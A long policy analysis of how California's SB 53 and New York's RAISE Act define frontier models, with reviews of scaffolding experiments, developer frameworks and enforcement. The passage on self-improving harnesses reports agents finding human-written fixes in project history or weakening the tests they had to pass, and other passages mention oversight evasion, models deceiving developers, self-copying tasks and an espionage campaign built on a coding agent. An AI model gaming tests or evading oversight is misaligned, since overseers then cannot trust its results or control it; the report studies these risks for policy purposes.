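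The lost coverage mainly concerns small models and work by other people. If a lab spends $6 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, the smaller model no longer counts as a frontier model unless the larger one's training compute carries over, which is unlikely under the shared definition. Under the June text, a failure of controls on modifying a frontier model could also be a safety incident. The 2026 text treats unauthorized modification of the weights as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury.

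### New York's definitions beside California's

Section 1420, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), matches SB 53 on the definitions of an AI model and a foundation model, the 10^26 training-compute threshold, the rule that compute is counted cumulatively, the "has used, or intends to use" clause and the revenue test.

The shared wording raises the same questions in both states, but New York's text lacks two passages that bear on the answers in California. One directs courts to construe the California law liberally, which helps the argument that retrieval, memory and scaffolding count as material modifications. The other, in the legislature's findings, acknowledges that models behind the frontier may need further legislation, which helps the opposite argument.

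New York's drafting history favours counting only changes to the weights. The June text listed modifying a model and combining it with other software as separate things to test for. That suggests that New York's lawmakers didn't think of adding software as a kind of modification, although the items in the list could overlap. The June text was a law that the same Legislature passed and then replaced, so it is better evidence of what the new words mean than the vetoed SB 1047 is for SB 53.

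DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. It does not list fine-tuning among these activities. It advises clients to check whether their own "current training" exceeds the threshold or is intended to, which fits the view that a fine-tuner counts only its own computing.

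SB 53's whistleblower protections cover risks from foundation models below the compute threshold, including smaller models that become dangerous when given tools. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so it lacks even this limited coverage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

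### Groups acting in concert

New York defines a "person" to include individuals, companies, joint ventures and any other nongovernmental "organization or group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 does not define the word, so a California court would have to rely on its ordinary meaning or on a general definition elsewhere in the state's codes.

The difference matters when companies agree to split the training of a model, as the two subsidiaries in the SB 53 example did with 8 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations. In New York, two such companies can count as a single person that has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is therefore a frontier developer, even if they have no common owner.

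Two developers would hardly count as a group acting in concert just because they used the same model. If one publishes its weights and an unrelated developer trains the model further, the two have no common plan. The gap for unrelated companies that each stay below the threshold therefore remains in New York. A contract under which one company trains a base model for another to finish would be a much clearer case of acting in concert.

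Partners who add memory or scaffolding to a model may be acting in concert to sell a product, but a frontier developer is a person who trained a frontier model. The better reading is that partners count together as a frontier developer only if they cooperated in the training. Otherwise a startup could become part of a frontier developer just by designing an app with a large lab.

A company could argue that the phrase covers only groups with some lasting organisation, because it ends a list made up mostly of organisations. But the list includes joint ventures, which may exist for a single project. The company could also point out that lawmakers removed a provision in the March 2025 bill telling courts to disregard corporate formalities in some cases. But that provision was about making affiliates share liability, not whose computing counts.

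The phrase was in both 2025 versions, and lawmakers kept it when they replaced the main definitions with California's. They may have done so deliberately or simply carried it over, but a court has to give it some effect either way. The article has no provision on how a group should comply, so one report might do for all its members, or each might have to publish its own. It is also unclear whether two unrelated partners with $300 million in revenue each would together count as a large frontier developer, though treating them as one person would suggest that they do.

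### Incidents involving models that others have modified

Hochul's approval memo also covered frontier models that "an unaffiliated third party" has modified. As DWT quotes the memo, Hochul and lawmakers agreed that an incident report on such a model "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". This would have helped a developer whose weights someone had downloaded and changed, since the developer might know little about the modified copy or how its owner was using it.

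Section 1422 sets the reporting rules and does not contain the provision. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The form has no separate field for changes made by a third party.

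The omission may not matter much in practice. A developer can write in the description that it does not know how someone altered the model and can amend the report later. It also has no deadline until it knows enough to believe that an incident has happened. Another section allows a large frontier developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

The memo is better evidence of whether a developer must report on modified copies at all. An incident report stating that the developer has limited knowledge of someone else's modification makes sense only if developers may sometimes file reports on modified copies. This somewhat supports reading "its frontier models" to include copies that other people have changed. But Hochul referred to a report, "if any", which leaves open whether the developer has to file it. Lawmakers may also have left the provision out because they decided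 that modified copies were not the original developer's concern.

### Disclosure statements and new rules

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. Section 1428, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the statement to give the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or there is a "material change to the information reported". It must also pay a share of the running costs of the office that oversees the law, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

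That last condition concerns the information in the statement, not the model. A developer that doubles its model's capabilities with better tools has not changed its address or its owners, so it does not have to renew. However, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which could include a list of frontier models and their training compute. A large new training run might then require a renewal, but new scaffolding still would not unless the office also required information about tools or capabilities.

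The same section allows penalties of $1,000 a day if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. A startup that runs a downloaded model on its own servers in New York should be safe from these penalties unless fine-tuning the model makes it a frontier developer and it also meets the revenue test. The penalties apply to a disclosure "required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The clumsy wording could still worry downstream companies, because the startup is certainly operating the model and the article does not define "large frontier model".

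Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the article "as needed" and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. DWT contrasts this with SB 53, which does not give the responsible state agency broad rulemaking power. New York's office could probably settle some questions the shared definition leaves open, such as whether computing used to generate synthetic training data counts, or which modifications are material. It could also ask frontier developers to report large capability gains from tools.

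The office almost certainly could not lower the threshold to 10^25 operations or replace it with a capability test, because an agency may fill gaps in a statute but not rewrite it. The same objection would apply to a rule that counted a document store as training, given the words "trained using". The article leaves larger changes to the Legislature, since the office's annual reports, which begin in 2028, must include any updates to the law that it recommends. Lawmakers are already considering a second RAISE Act, which would give regulators more authority over model development, according to *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

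### The registration portal

Hochul opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026). Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) described the law as already in effect when the portal opened, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the portal. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks and assess advanced AI systems independently, according to 張. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New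 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Companies must decide for themselves whether they are large frontier developers and therefore have to register. The answer is obvious for a lab that has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, but harder for a company like the bank in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model. If the original developer's compute counts as the bank's own, the bank has to register and help pay for the office.

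The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. If it includes only companies that train very large models themselves, the list will show how the industry interprets the definition, but not whether a court would agree.

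## Experiments on capability gained without retraining, 2023 to 2026

On the better reading of both state laws, a model can gain any amount of skill from a document store, saved notes or new software without getting closer to the 10^26 threshold. How much capability the definitions leave out therefore depends on the size of these gains. Researchers began measuring them in 2023, and by 2026 some were keeping a model's weights fixed while another program rewrote the software around it.

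### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test are not worth the same as ten on a trivia quiz, which makes it hard to compare a calculator with a search engine. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, chose training compute as the common unit. They ran no experiments of their own. They took results from other papers and estimated how many times more training compute a plain model would need to do as well as the improved one. They called this ratio the compute-equivalent gain:

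1. Take a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its score on a task.
2. Add the tool, prompt or scaffolding, and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a plain model of the same family would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. If those figures held for every task, the threshold would miss many models that could match the ones it covers. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would need a gain of only 1.7 to match a model at the threshold that used none of these techniques. With a gain of 5, a model would need only 2 × 10^25 operations, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

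| Technique | Weights changed | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Yes | About 1 to over 20 | Unchanged |
| Retrieval of similar text | Yes | About 1 to 43 | Up to 1.1 times |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | No | About 2 to over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | No | About 9 on several tests, over 67 on one | About 10 times |
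| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | No | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times |

The first two techniques involved some fine-tuning to teach the model to use tools or retrieved text. This fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent of the original training compute for Toolformer and under 3.3 percent for retrieval, so adding it to a model's total would rarely change whether the model crosses a compute threshold.

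The wide ranges are the main problem with the measure. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on factual and arithmetic questions, although GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute. Access to a translation system hardly improved Toolformer's translations. A calculator can make a small model as good as a huge one at arithmetic without improving its chemistry, whereas more training tends to improve most abilities at once. A 20-fold gain on one test therefore doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the compute.

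Some of the numbers are also implausibly large, because if plain models improve only slowly at a task as they grow, even a modest improvement corresponds to an enormous amount of training. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. C′ can't be estimated when a bare language model can't do the task at all, such as operating a chemistry robot. Davidson and colleagues left much of the scaffolding they reviewed unscored for this reason, although scaffolding is one of the additions that matter most here.

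The comparison models were another weakness. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1-405B had nearly 39. GPT-3 used its compute inefficiently, so the ratio overstates how impressive it is to beat it. Toolformer's base model was trained with only 1.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a six-thousandth of the threshold. Davidson and colleagues said it was unclear how the gains would change with larger models, or how large the combined gain from several techniques would be.

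A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to project the gains forward and concluded that the data were insufficient. It relied on an "average task", which it acknowledged was ill-defined, and called for experiments on how the techniques combine.

### Experiments with frozen weights

Shah and Kathrotia (2026) ran one such experiment at Google, described in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* ("harness" is another word for scaffolding). They froze the weights of Gemini 3.8 Flash and had it fix bugs in two open-source Python projects, SymPy and Django. It started with 142 lines of scaffolding that let it run commands and read and edit files, with a limit of 12 turns. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, then studied Flash's failures on 12 SymPy bugs and rewrote the scaffolding.

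The test used 40 other bugs, 20 from each project. The researchers removed the projects' version history, where a model could have found the real fixes, and graded the results with tests the model couldn't see. They compared several ways of improving the system, then moved the resulting systems unchanged to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

| Set-up | Flash: bugs fixed of 40 | Flash: tokens per bug | Argon: bugs fixed of 40 | Argon: tokens per bug |
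|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffolding | 2 | 114,800 | 4 | 140,400 |
| Best of three attempts | 2 | 237,600 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Saved written rules | 1 | 60,500 | 6 | 143,900 |
| Complete rewrite, unchecked | 17 | 451,600 | 12 | 284,700 |
| One part at a time, with checks | 16 | 46,700 | 15 | 64,800 |

With the original scaffolding, Flash mostly used up its 12 turns rereading long files, and sometimes it stopped without having changed anything. The successful version shortened old output, showed files in sections, and prevented the model from stopping until its code compiled and a test had passed. With this version, Flash was eight times as successful and used less than half as many tokens. The complete rewrite did about as well, but largely because it allowed 28 turns, and one of its runs used over 2.8 million tokens.

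The saved rules, a simple form of memory, did not work. Flash's first rule was never to finish with an empty or untested change, but on the Django bugs the share of runs that stopped without a proper check rose from 15 to 30 percent. A few lines of code that blocked the exit did work.

These results do not show that scaffolding generally makes a model eight times better, because the starting point was very poor and much of the gain came from repairing it. With only 40 bugs, a score of 16 is compatible with a true success rate of about 26 to 55 percent. The one-bug difference between the two best versions is therefore too small to show which is better, but the improvement from 2 to 16 is much too large to be chance. A stronger model wrote the new code, so some of Flash's gain came from that model's skill, although Flash's weights stayed fixed.

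The most important result for a compute threshold is that Flash fixed 16 bugs with good scaffolding, while the stronger Argon fixed 4 with bad scaffolding. A customer with Argon would also give it good scaffolding, however, and when both models used the same improved version, Flash fixed 16 bugs and Argon fixed 15. That version suited Flash because it was based on Flash's mistakes, and 40 bugs may be too few to reveal Argon's advantage.

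The search for better scaffolding took 100 trial runs of 115,000 tokens each. At 8 × 10^11 operations per token for a model with 400 billion active parameters, that comes to about 9 × 10^18 operations, or roughly a ten-millionth of the threshold. This leaves out the computing that Carbon used to write the code, but that would have to be implausibly large to affect the result. Even if a court counted all of it toward Flash's total, the total would barely change.

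*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a technical report on an agent for TaoLive's digital avatars, describes smaller gains in a system that was already fairly good. The developers kept the model fixed and changed the agent's skills, prompts and tools. AI proposed the edits and a person approved them. The first round raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but lowered a separate effectiveness score to 84.16. After the second round, accuracy was 92.55 and effectiveness was 92.75. Two more rounds, which added rules for rare cases, made one or both scores worse, so the developers kept the second version. All the scores come from the development set used to guide the changes, so they are weaker evidence than results on new tasks would be.

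In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, rewrote its own scaffolding without help from a stronger model. The paper tested the result on the tasks the model had practised on and on held-back tasks, and described the outcome as evidence of both the potential and the limits of the approach.

The held-back tasks matter because this kind of search easily overfits to the tasks used to score it. In their review of other work, Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which unrestricted rewriting achieved the highest score on the practice tasks but almost no gain on different ones, and more than doubled token use. In other experiments, agents found the human-written fix in a project's history or weakened the tests they were supposed to pass. A gain published without held-back tasks and a grader the agents can't change could come partly or entirely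 from cheating.

### Diminishing gains and possible ceilings

A better model sometimes makes a piece of scaffolding unnecessary. Argon never finished with an empty change, even with the original scaffolding, so the code that prevented Flash from doing so had no effect. But Argon still wasted turns rereading long files, and the code that shortened those files helped it a lot.

Step-by-step prompting may be losing value in the same way. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains than in the original experiments.

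In experiments that Shah and Kathrotia review, mid-capability models benefit most from better scaffolding. Weak models have trouble following its instructions, and the strongest models can already do much of what it helps with, except on long, complicated tasks. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly expect simple tools to help less as models improve, but think that systems with many steps and tools can help strong models more than weak ones. If they are right, the worrying gains are growing among the strongest models, which are more likely to be above the training-compute threshold already.

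Software may also be limited in what it can get out of fixed weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats the weights as a ceiling on what any scaffolding the model can build will achieve, and describes current coding agents as bounded editors rather than runaway processes. The paper exempts systems that change their own weights from this argument. One such system, SEAL, writes its own fine-tuning data, but it got worse at earlier tasks as its updates accumulated.

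A model may still be able to improve considerably before reaching this limit. Flash fixed 2 bugs in one case and 16 in another with the same weights. The limit also may not apply to scaffolding that people or stronger models write. *Audit the Scaffold* acknowledges that its data do not include the decisive experiment, which would vary only the scaffolding while keeping a large model's weights fixed.

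### How many models are above the threshold

There is no good current count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list of large models, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 entries estimated at 10^25 operations or more. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate, so the true number could have been higher.

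In May 2026, Sexton wrote in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that "only a handful" of models were believed to have passed 10^26 operations, but the memo's sources were Epoch AI pages from 2025. Epoch AI's site summary links to survey data from July 2026 but names no training run larger than Grok 4's, which probably reflects what companies disclose more than what they have trained. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but its projections become much less certain further out, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 models for 2030.

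Some leading models have almost certainly stayed below the threshold. Sexton's list of seven frontier models includes DeepSeek V4. According to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek V4*, the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. The usual formula gives:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 tokens

DeepSeek would have had to train the model on about 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, around 22 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to this total, but it would have to use many times as much compute as the original training to reach the threshold.

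It is harder to tell whether GPT-5 was below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) judged that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it was better at coding and search. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was below the threshold when OpenAI released it as its best model. But the GPT-4.5 figure came from benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's article put the cost of training GPT-4.5 only slightly below Grok 4's, which would suggest that GPT-4.5 used much more compute than listed.

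OpenAI got this improvement from reinforcement learning, not from scaffolding. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for the original training as for everything after it. Epoch AI estimated that new reasoning techniques then let them cut the compute for original training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of original training and $2 million of later work could match one that cost $200 million to train. Both state laws count the compute used in later work, but that amount was so small that a model could improve a great deal with hardly any change in its total compute.

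Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because developers were increasing reinforcement learning so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the training budget, and further progress would then require larger totals again. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or less than about 6.3 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. For most of that period, a company could therefore lead the field without coming near the threshold.

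### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics of training-compute thresholds argue that training compute is no longer an adequate measure of what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Biden's revoked executive order accounted for the computing used when a model runs. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons for longer.

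That is the optimistic end of the range. MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, gives an example with a smaller difference in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. On a set of difficult science questions, a model trained with a tenth of a larger model's compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score the larger one reached with 111,300, or about 14 times as many. MIRI also found that extra computing at run time stopped improving results past a certain point, so a small model can't reach every score this way.

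*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes including both kinds of computing in one measure, roughly:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute used to run the model)

This would probably track performance better than training compute alone. But someone would have to choose a and b, and the customer often decides how long a model works on an answer. The same model could then be above a threshold for one customer and below it for another, and the developer could not have known this before training.

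Defenders of training-compute thresholds see that as a reason to keep the simpler number. They don't usually claim that training compute measures danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it an indirect proxy that is objective, available early and strong as a "primary trigger" for closer scrutiny. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a compute threshold burdens very few companies, since only a few can carry out training runs that large and they do so only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group that advised the state, similarly describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

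The experiments don't address another defence of the threshold. If new scaffolding improved every model by the same factor, the models with the most training compute would still be ahead, and the threshold would still identify them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that as training gets cheaper, more developers can reach any given level of performance, but the largest investors also get more for their money and may still reach new capabilities first. On this view, the threshold is useful because it identifies the developers who will encounter a danger first, even if others catch up later.

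Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model still limits what scaffolding can achieve. But they argue that once a cheap model with good tools can do something dangerous, the harm is the same even if a larger model can do it better, and many more people can get the cheap model. They want to keep the existing rules for models and add rules for systems, companies and cloud providers.

A compute threshold is a sensible first filter, but there has to be some other way of noticing a dangerous model that falls below it. Wrongly including a harmless model is a smaller problem, since its developer just publishes an unnecessary report. Sexton notes that European officials can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold because of its capabilities. California and New York have no equivalent, and their threshold is ten times higher. The defenders' argument therefore supports the European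 arrangement better than it supports the two state laws.

### Dangerous capabilities

These experiments tested bug-fixing, arithmetic, factual questions and a digital avatar. None measured whether better scaffolding could help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Fixing bugs is fairly closely related to cyberattacks, because both involve reading unfamiliar code, running it and learning from the errors. It has very little to do with growing a pathogen, which requires practical laboratory skill and has no automatic test the model can use to check whether it has succeeded.

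Early work with agents gave mixed results. Davidson and colleagues describe a GPT-4 system that could search the web, plan a chemical synthesis and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot. It synthesised several substances, and a request as short as "Synthesize Ibuprofen" was enough to start it. GPT-4 alone could not have done the physical work. Other researchers tested four agents on tasks related to surviving and copying themselves online. The agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none was competent enough to finish harder tasks such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, even though scaffolding gave them the means to act.

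The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to Goemans and colleagues. No model known to Epoch AI had passed 10^26 operations by then, so the model inside Big Sleep was probably below the threshold. Finding one vulnerability is an offensive skill, though it falls far short of causing a billion dollars of damage. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for an espionage campaign. Epoch AI's speculative estimates for the Claude models released that spring fall on both sides of the threshold, so it isn't clear whether the attack needed a model above it.

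Goemans and colleagues also point to gains that ordinary experiments can't detect, because the gains depend on information the testers don't have, such as classified vulnerabilities or unpublished data on pathogens. A government could connect a modest model to this information and get results that the model's developer couldn't have predicted.

In a direct test, researchers would give the best available tools to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. They would then compare its performance on dangerous tasks with that of a larger model, tested first without tools and then with the same tools. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* recommended testing dangerous capabilities directly instead of inferring them from compute-equivalent gains. A regulator can't determine from a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on arithmetic whether a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations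 is safe to ignore.

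## Duties that follow changes to a frontier model, in force since January 2026

A model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model whatever its developer adds to it later, but additions such as better tools can give the developer new duties. The main one, in force in California since 1 January 2026, is to publish a transparency report before or when releasing "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". SB 53 doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

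### When a change calls for a new report

According to AGORA's copy of the act, every frontier developer's report must give basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document many labs already publish with a new model.

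Suppose a large developer releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in February. In April it adds a code-execution tool and memory that lasts between sessions. In June it spends another 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning and releases the result. The June update changes the weights using only 0.5% of the original training compute. The April update could easily add more capability without changing the weights, as new scaffolding did in Shah and Kathrotia's bug-fixing experiment.

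The June version is clearly modified, so the only question is whether the change is substantial. For April, the developer could argue that it hasn't modified the model and has only combined it with other software, which the act's definition of "deploy" lists separately from modification. That argument is weaker under the reporting rule than in the count of training compute, because the rule doesn't contain the words "trained using". The report also covers intended uses and assessed risks, and both can change when a chatbot becomes an agent that runs code.

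Developers rely on surrounding software to show that their models are safe. The safeguards in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) include input and output filters and system prompts, which are standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. A developer that cites a filter as evidence that a model is safe will struggle to explain why a tool that runs code doesn't affect the model's risk.

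The text allows either answer for April. Because the act requires the developer to explain how it "determines" that a model is substantially modified, a court would probably accept any reasonable criterion that the developer had published and applied consistently. The wording of the frameworks is therefore important.

### The developers' criteria

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework never uses the phrase "substantially modified". Its nearest equivalent is a rule on updating model reports, which OpenAI treats as the same thing as California's transparency reports. OpenAI promises to update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting a model's risks. Its three examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities,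 "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The second would cover the April tools if they made the model materially more dangerous.

OpenAI limits this promise to models subject to the EU's AI Act. This may exclude very few models, since the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's and a frontier model sold in Europe would normally exceed it. But the promise wouldn't cover a model that OpenAI offered only in the United States. OpenAI also says it will update the report after completing a risk assessment, whereas SB 53 requires publication by the time the modified version is released.

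OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed "since the last update", if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. Measuring change from the last update is sensible, because a developer that compared each version only with the one before could make many small improvements without ever reporting one. But SB 53 has no exception for a model whose developer plans to release a more capable one within a month.

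This probably does not satisfy the act for every frontier model. OpenAI could argue that it need not repeat the statutory phrase and that its risk-based rule describes how it decides. That is a fair answer for models covered by the EU's law. For any other models, the framework has only a passage on "light touch" evaluations, which OpenAI "may" run when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

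xAI's first framework for SB 53, dated 30 December 2025, has no test for modification. In it, xAI promised to share benchmark results "upon new major releases", without defining a major release, and to update the framework before launching major new capabilities. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, comes closer to having a test. In it, xAI promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. The framework also lists events that may lead to a smaller evaluation, including the release of an updated model and "use or integrations into xAI's systems" that materially increase risk. This evaluation helps xAI decide whether to update its report.

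The near-identical wording probably comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which both companies cite. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the same Code and also has a section on updating model reports. European rules seem to provide a test that California did not define.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. The announcement lists the risks and safeguards the framework covers but includes no test for substantial modification. On its transparency pages, Anthropic (2026) says it publishes a system card or an addendum "with each new model family release" and a broader risk report every three to six months. Under this practice, new tools could appear in the next risk report without getting their own system card.

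| Developer and document | Words closest to a criterion | New tools, memory or scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 framework | "capabilities materially change through further post-training"; "use or integrations" | Integrations count if they materially increase risk, for models under the EU's law; memory and scaffolding are not named as triggers |
| xAI, December 2025 framework | "upon new major releases" | No rule |
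| xAI, June 2026 framework | "the release of an updated model"; "use or integrations" | Integrations that materially increase risk may prompt an evaluation |
| Anthropic, stated practice in July 2026 | "each new model family release" | No separate rule; regular risk reports could cover them |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The list does not reliably show how these four companies handle model modifications under SB 53, because its entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are older voluntary policies, and both companies have since written separate documents for the law.

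### New products on existing models

The April kind of change, which adds retrieval, tools or scaffolding to an existing model, is common in Anthropic's own products. Products that Anthropic described in July 2026 include Claude for Life Sciences, which connects its models to scientific services such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and adds skills for tasks such as checking the quality of RNA sequencing data. They also include Claude for Small Business, which connects the models to accounting and office software and supplies ready-made workflows.

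Under Anthropic's stated practice, neither product would need a system card unless it came with a new model family. That seems reasonable for software that helps a shop close its monthly accounts. The life-sciences product is a harder case because biological weapons are among the risks Anthropic's framework addresses. A search tool for published papers may add little risk that counts under SB 53, which excludes risks from information publicly available in a similar form. Skills that help a user carry out laboratory work could add more. A criterion based on model families would treat the two products alike, while a developer following OpenAI's rule on integrations would at least consider whether one of them increased risk.

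### Internal use

A lab's staff often use a model with more tools and fewer restrictions than customers have. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight controls. The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it uses a frontier model "extensively" internally.

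Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty applies whether or not the developer thinks it has modified the model. If engineers give a model long-term memory and let it run experiments overnight, any later assessment should reflect the added risk, even though the weights are the same and no customer has used the new set-up.

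The duty has two weaknesses. The developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, and the act requires a summary of "any assessment" without saying how often the developer must assess a model. A developer that assessed a model once, before adding the memory, might have nothing new to send. The public can't check what developers send, because the summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law.

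The frameworks give little detail on changes to models already in internal use. In December 2025, xAI promised to review risks such as "oversight evasion" before "extensive rollout" for internal use. OpenAI applies its framework to internally deployed models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Neither passage explains what happens when staff give new tools to a model already in wide internal use.

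### Breaking one's own framework

A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it has published. A later gain in capability can therefore create a legal duty even if the developer doesn't regard the model as modified. For example, if a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can carry out a cyberattack without help, and new scaffolding gives the model that ability, the developer must add the safeguards.

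Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalties cover missing or non-compliant documents, false statements about risk or compliance, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework. The act doesn't explain how to count violations. A developer that released a substantially modified model without the report its framework called for might have committed two violations, one for the missing report and one for breaching the framework. For any developer large enough to face the penalty, $2 million would be less than 0.4 percent of the previous year's revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish the shorter report but face no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

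The amount at stake also depends on how firmly a developer words its commitments. OpenAI says it "will" update its report in the circumstances it lists, at least for models covered by the EU's law, so failing to do so would be a breach. xAI says it "may" conduct an evaluation when new integrations increase risk, so not conducting one is unlikely to be a breach. The act therefore gives cautious developers a reason to keep their criteria vague, although a framework so vague that it omits a required topic might itself be non-compliant.

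Whether a developer has violated SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the model was the first OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

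OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model lacked this ability but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the relevant documents weren't ambiguous at all. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

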